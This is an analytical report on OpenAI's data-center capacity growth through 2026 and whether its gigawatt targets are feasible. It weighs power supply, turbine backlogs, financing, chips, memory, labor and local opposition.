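Abilene gained 618 MW of IT power between the end of 2025 and November 2026. If OpenAI's earlier 1.9 GW was IT power and OpenAI kept all of it, the company had at least 2.5 GW by then. This total excludes capacity that Microsoft, CoreWeave, Amazon and other providers added for OpenAI during the year.

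Spending suggests a much higher figure. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing, and if its capacity grew steadily, it averaged about 1.25 GW that year. That is $13 billion per gigawatt-year, almost the same as the rate implied by Oracle's $300 billion contract. At this price, $50 billion would pay for an average of 3.8 GW through 2026. If capacity began the year at 1.9 GW and grew steadily, it would have to reach about 5.7 GW by the end of the year to average that much.

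Reaching 5.7 GW would be a third tripling in a row, but that figure is probably too high. Some of the $50 billion may be deposits or payments for capacity that will start later, and OpenAI may not have spent it all. The true figure is most likely between 2.5 GW and 5.7 GW, so OpenAI probably added between 12 and 73 MW a week during 2026.

### The weekly goal in 2026

OpenAI's statements about infrastructure became more specific in 2026, but they gave less prominence to the goal of one gigawatt a week. The April announcement covered gigawatts secured, new sites and water use but did not include a weekly rate, and in a July post the company played down the importance of scale.

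In a podcast interview on September 10, Friar compared the buildout to laying railways, because OpenAI has to pay now for capacity that will become available one to three years later. According to 赵, in *OpenAI CFO：当AI让一切“经验”贬值，什么才是企业的稀缺品？*, she said her team was spending much of its effort on 2030 to 2035. To meet its 2033 target, OpenAI would have to be adding a gigawatt a week or more in those years.

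After the first 800 MW at the Ohio campus, SB Energy would have to add about 35 MW a week to finish by the end of 2032. OpenAI would need about 29 campuses growing at that rate at the same time to meet its goal of a gigawatt a week. If each had the 35,000 construction jobs OpenAI expects in Ohio, they would need about a million construction workers in total.

Altman still hopes that robots will do part of this work. He returned to the subject on October 29, 2026, in an interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*). Altman said that OpenAI would direct its robotics program at data centers, and that self-replicating data centers, which would help build more of themselves, were "within grasp" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

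Robots could ease a shortage of builders and perhaps lower costs, but they would help less with the obstacles that OpenAI's partners faced in 2026. In New Mexico, Oracle was worried about the power supply. Most of the Ohio campus depends on permits, new power plants and transmission lines. Robots might help build the plants and lines, but they cannot speed up the permits.

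## How feasible outside analysts judge the targets

OpenAI is aiming for 30 GW by 2030. Altman set a target of 250 GW by 2033 in a note to staff, and the goal of a gigawatt a week has no date. Most published doubts are about the 250 GW target, and they are well founded. They apply much less to the 30 GW target, which looks achievable on current industry forecasts if OpenAI can keep paying for it.

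### Growth rates

If OpenAI kept tripling its capacity every year, as it did in 2024 and 2025, it would go from 1.9 GW to about 51 GW at the end of 2028 and 154 GW a year later. It would add about 103 GW in 2029, twice its goal of one gigawatt a week (52 GW a year), and would pass 250 GW in mid-2030. But OpenAI has kept up that pace for only two years, and from a very small base.

World supply is a better test of the targets. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the world to add about 30 GW of AI capacity in 2026, 50 GW in 2027, 70 GW in 2028 and 90 to 100 GW in 2029. He gave this forecast in a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*.

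| Target | Yearly growth needed from 1.9 GW | Added at the target's peak | Share of the world's expected additions in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 GW by 2030 | 74% | 12.7 GW in 2030 | about 13% |
| A gigawatt a week | no date given | 52 GW a year | about 55% |
| 250 GW by 2033 | 84% | 114 GW in 2033 | about 120% |

The last column makes 250 GW look somewhat harder than it is, because the world should be adding more capacity in 2033 than in 2029. On the same forecast, OpenAI cannot keep tripling its capacity past 2028, because it would need half of the world's new capacity in 2028 and all of it in 2029.

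Epoch AI also warns against treating the recent growth as a stable trend. It points out that Nvidia's AI sales jumped in 2023 and then settled at about 70% growth a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its output. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies together start with a fifth of the world's AI compute. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, they hold about 80% of it within five years. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the industry.

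The 30 GW target requires much less than this. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast is for "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, it is about twice what steady growth toward 30 GW would require by then. Dylan Patel is more optimistic, expecting OpenAI to end 2026 above 5 GW, and OpenAI and Anthropic together to take 40% to 50% of the capacity added in 2027. If they split that evenly and keep the same share in 2028, OpenAI would reach 30 GW around the end of 2028. His count includes machines that cloud companies use to serve the labs' models, so it is probably higher than OpenAI's own.

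SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to build at nearly the speed OpenAI's targets require, and much sooner. It intends to add 10 GW in 2027 alone, and analysts call that realistic, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* describes a scenario in which AI speeds up growth across the whole economy, to 30% in 2035. The leading company still doesn't reach a gigawatt a week until 2036, when AI worldwide draws twice as much power as the United States generates today. That estimate may be too late, since the post pairs $2 trillion of AI spending in 2030 with about 66 GW of capacity, and Dylan Patel now expects the world to add that much in 2028. Shifting the scenario two years earlier would still put the weekly goal in 2034, after the deadline for 250 GW.

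### Whether anyone can build enough power plants

Liam Denning, an energy columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, argues in the Taipei Times that nobody can build enough gas plants for 250 GW in under a decade. He cites Hugh Wynne, a utilities analyst, who puts the fastest sustained pace of the past 15 years at 12.5 GW a year. Doubling that pace immediately would add only 200 GW in eight years. The actual shortfall would be larger because turbines, unlike data centers, do not run constantly at full power. Denning puts the cost of the turbines at $450 billion and adds that OpenAI's competitors want dozens of gigawatts each.

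The 12.5 GW figure comes from a period when US electricity demand hardly grew, so it is weak evidence of how fast the industry could build. Denning mentions that developers built more than 200 GW of gas plants in the first decade of the 2000s, an average of at least 20 GW a year. But eight years at 20 GW a year would add only 160 GW, so his conclusion about 250 GW still holds if most of the capacity is in the United States and runs on gas. It does not extend to 30 GW, because even at Wynne's pace developers would build about 62 GW of gas plants in five years, though OpenAI would have to compete for them.

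Two academics raised concerns about a smaller target, the 17 GW of projects that OpenAI had under way in September 2025. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman’s AI empire will devour as much power as New York*, quotes Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, who expected less than a gigawatt of new nuclear power before 2030. Fengqi You, an energy engineer at Cornell, saw little spare capacity of any kind in the short term. Chien's estimate mostly rules out new nuclear power, Altman's favorite source, before 2030, but he expected gas, wind, solar and storage to supply most of the power anyway.

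The weekly goal looks hardest to meet when compared with national figures. The United States added 51 GW of generating capacity of all kinds in 2024, according to OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), which urged the government to aim for 100 GW a year. One company building a gigawatt a week would need 52 GW a year. The 51 GW is also nameplate capacity, the most that plants can produce in ideal conditions, whereas a data center needs firm power, which is available at any hour.

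Epoch AI counts about 80% of a gas plant's nameplate capacity as firm and about a fifth of a solar farm's. It puts US solar installations in 2024 at 40 GW, or 8 GW of firm power. If that figure is comparable with OpenAI's total for new US capacity that year, other sources added 11 GW. Even if all 11 GW were firm, the total would be 19 GW, little more than a third of the 52 GW a year that the weekly goal requires.

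These conversions come from Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), which nevertheless concludes that power shortages will delay US data centers by months, not years. Epoch AI assumes that all US AI will need 100 GW by 2030, toward the high end of forecasts. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy planned to build gas turbines with a combined capacity of more than 200 GW by then, though much of that will go abroad. Solar farms could add 40 GW of firm power. Chips cost about ten times as much as power in a leading data center, so AI companies can afford to outbid other customers for electricity.

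This argument supports the 30 GW target well but the 250 GW target only weakly, since Epoch AI doubts that even the whole US industry will need 250 GW by 2030. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity limits US computing capacity more than anything else does. The two views are compatible, because even the tightest limit may cause a delay of only months.

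Gas turbine orders in 2026 suggest longer delays for anyone who has not already ordered. In July, GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). In August, Siemens Energy had a backlog of close to 70 GW, with waits of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). By November, Siemens Energy thought high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

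A large turbine ordered today would therefore arrive between late 2029 and 2031, too late to help much with a 2030 deadline. Manufacturers are expanding, and the Italian company Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US market, according to Sonal Patel's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026). But GE Vernova and Siemens Energy planned a combined output of about 54 GW in 2028 for customers worldwide, and adding a gigawatt a week powered by gas alone would use nearly all of it.

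### On-site gas, flexible demand and sites abroad

A data center that generates its own power doesn't have to wait for a grid connection, but it still has to wait for turbines. Developers can shorten that wait by using smaller turbines derived from jet engines. According to Epoch AI, these take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, compared with 36 to 48 months for a large, more efficient plant. They can cost over 50% more, but the extra cost matters less to a data center than to a utility. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that generation makes up about 7% of a data center's cost, so even paying twice as much for it would be worthwhile if chips would otherwise sit idle.

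Flexible demand could free up more power more quickly. Utilities build grids for a few hours of peak demand each year, so most of the time they have capacity to spare. Epoch AI cites a Duke University study that found the US grid could take on about 76 GW of new data centers if those data centers cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%, during the hours when the grid is most strained. A 1% cut would make room for 126 GW.

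Varun Sivaram, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, applies the idea to the 250 GW. He told Colvin (2025), in *Companies like OpenAI are sucking up power at a historic rate*, that grids and power plants cannot supply that much on Altman's schedule. But if every AI data center were flexible for less than 2% of the time, he said, the world could meet Altman's goal "today". Sivaram founded Emerald AI, which sells software to make data centers' power use flexible. The Duke figures do not support such a large claim for the United States, since even 126 GW is half of 250 GW, and other companies would use much of it. But in a trial with Oracle in Phoenix, his company cut a data center's power use on a hot day without degrading the computing.

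OpenAI has begun to accept such terms. It is planning a campus in Georgia with 3.2 GW of contracted power, and its agreement lets the utility cut up to 1 GW of that, almost a third, when demand is high, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). But flexibility cannot fully replace new plants. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that the US Energy Secretary's advisory board found data centers would still need firm power.

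Denning's calculation covers US gas plants, while Altman's 250 GW was for data centers worldwide, so OpenAI could also build abroad. Gulf states are offering developers energy and capital, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, but it also finds that US projects move faster than those in most other countries. In the Gulf, a long crisis over the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt investment in AI, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. OpenAI's record abroad is poor so far, with a project paused in Britain and a site abandoned in Norway.

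### Money and who carries the risk

OpenAI's spending plans are large enough to pay for 30 GW. Growing from 1.9 GW to 30 GW at a constant percentage rate would use about 51 gigawatt-years of capacity from 2026 through 2030. Dylan Patel puts the basic cost of compute at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year, so the total would be $510 billion to $765 billion. The $600 billion that OpenAI announced in February 2026 is within that range, and the $856 billion in its July presentation is above it. Stan notes that the February figure was for compute and the July figure was for computing power and infrastructure, so part of the increase may be a change of definition.

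It is less certain that OpenAI can earn the money. The July presentation forecasts revenue of $350 billion in 2030, against roughly $36 billion in 2026, so revenue would have to grow about 77% a year for four years, or nearly 5% a month. Fortune reported in December, citing the Wall Street Journal, that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had hardly moved in two months. Two flat months are weak evidence against a four-year forecast, but OpenAI also made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to The Next Web. Dylan Patel had thought that it might turn a profit that quarter, so his other forecasts deserve some caution.

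OpenAI expects to burn $278 billion of cash from 2026 through 2030, down from the $305 billion it projected in May. Planned spending can rise while the cash burn falls because partners pay for much of the construction. A cloud company typically borrows against its contract with OpenAI to build the data center, and the cloud company's spending on buildings and chips never appears in OpenAI's cash flow.

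Other companies have thus borrowed against OpenAI's promise to pay. If its revenue falls short, the builders and their lenders take the first losses, along with guarantors such as Nvidia at the Ohio campus. Electricity customers may bear some of the cost too. Denning cites Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard, who warn that households could subsidize power plants and lines built for data centers. After the boom in building gas-fired power plants in the early 2000s, demand stopped growing and much of the independent power industry went bankrupt.

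If OpenAI grew steadily toward its 250 GW target, it would have an average of about 187 GW running in 2033. At the same prices, that capacity would cost $1.9 trillion to $2.8 trillion that year, or five to eight times the revenue OpenAI forecasts for 2030.

### Chips, memory and labor

A gigawatt of IT power runs about 485,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, so a gigawatt a week would take about 25 million of them a year. Their computing power would equal that of about 62 million H100s, three times all the AI computing power that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. The goal would take fewer chips of a newer generation, because each draws more power. A chip from Nvidia's Rubin generation draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, roughly twice as much as its predecessor, according to S&P Global. If the rest of the system scales in proportion, the weekly goal would take about 12.5 million Rubin chips a year.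 The 30 GW target would take about 3 million in 2030, its busiest year.

Memory is already scarce. Dylan Patel earlier estimated that a gigawatt of Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers of advanced processors and 170,000 wafers of memory, according to the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, who cited the estimate while interviewing him. At a gigawatt a week, that is nearly 9 million memory wafers a year. New memory factories take about two years to build, and memory now accounts for roughly a third of the largest technology companies' capital spending, according to Kandek (2026), which summarizes another interview with Patel. AI orders and supply agreements take about half of available memory capacity, according to data from market researcher IDC reported by Android Authority in December 2026.

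High profits should eventually pay for more factories. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that Nvidia's 2025 earnings could cover three years of investment by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips. But expansion takes time. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, using mirrors from Carl Zeiss of Germany. Dylan Patel expects ASML to build about 100 of these machines a year by 2030. He thinks demand would justify more, but suppliers so far up the supply chain are slow to respond.

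Construction labor may also run short. The Abilene project employed more than 5,000 workers to build 1.2 GW. A large data center takes about two years to build, so a company finishing one gigawatt a week would have 104 GW under construction at any time. At Abilene's ratio, that would require about 430,000 workers. Scaling up OpenAI's job forecast for Ohio gives about a million. The United States has around 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers in all.

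### Local opposition

Communities can stop data center projects that have money, chips and power. Epoch AI reports that Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has its smallest Stargate site, has banned future data centers, and that residents have opposed the site in Saline Township, Michigan. In *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*, Collins (2026) reports that OpenAI tried to prevent similar resistance in Georgia by offering commitments to local people.

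Opposition became a national issue in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, when candidates who favor moratoriums or stricter conditions won races in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, where OpenAI has large projects. The next day, OpenAI executives discussed whether to revise the capacity they expect in 2027, according to Radar Digital's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. They had announced no cuts or delays. Penrod reports that executives at Siemens Energy, which gets some of its orders from data centers, thought the elections were unlikely to slow turbine orders.

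OpenAI can respond to a local ban by moving, as it did when it dropped the Abilene expansion, so scattered opposition is more likely to delay the 30 GW target than to prevent it. Moving would be harder under the larger targets because they need so many sites. In facility power, a gigawatt a week would require sites for the equivalent of about 43 Abilene campuses every year, and 250 GW would fill about 25 campuses the size of the one in Ohio.

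On November 5, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future US campuses that it owns and operates (EconoTimes, *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses*, 2026). It also wants people to call data centers "compute campuses" (Hale, *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*, 2026). The promise would not cover a campus like the one in Ohio, which SB Energy will own and operate. OpenAI also proposed industry rules to protect residents no matter who the builder is, but other companies or governments would have to adopt them.
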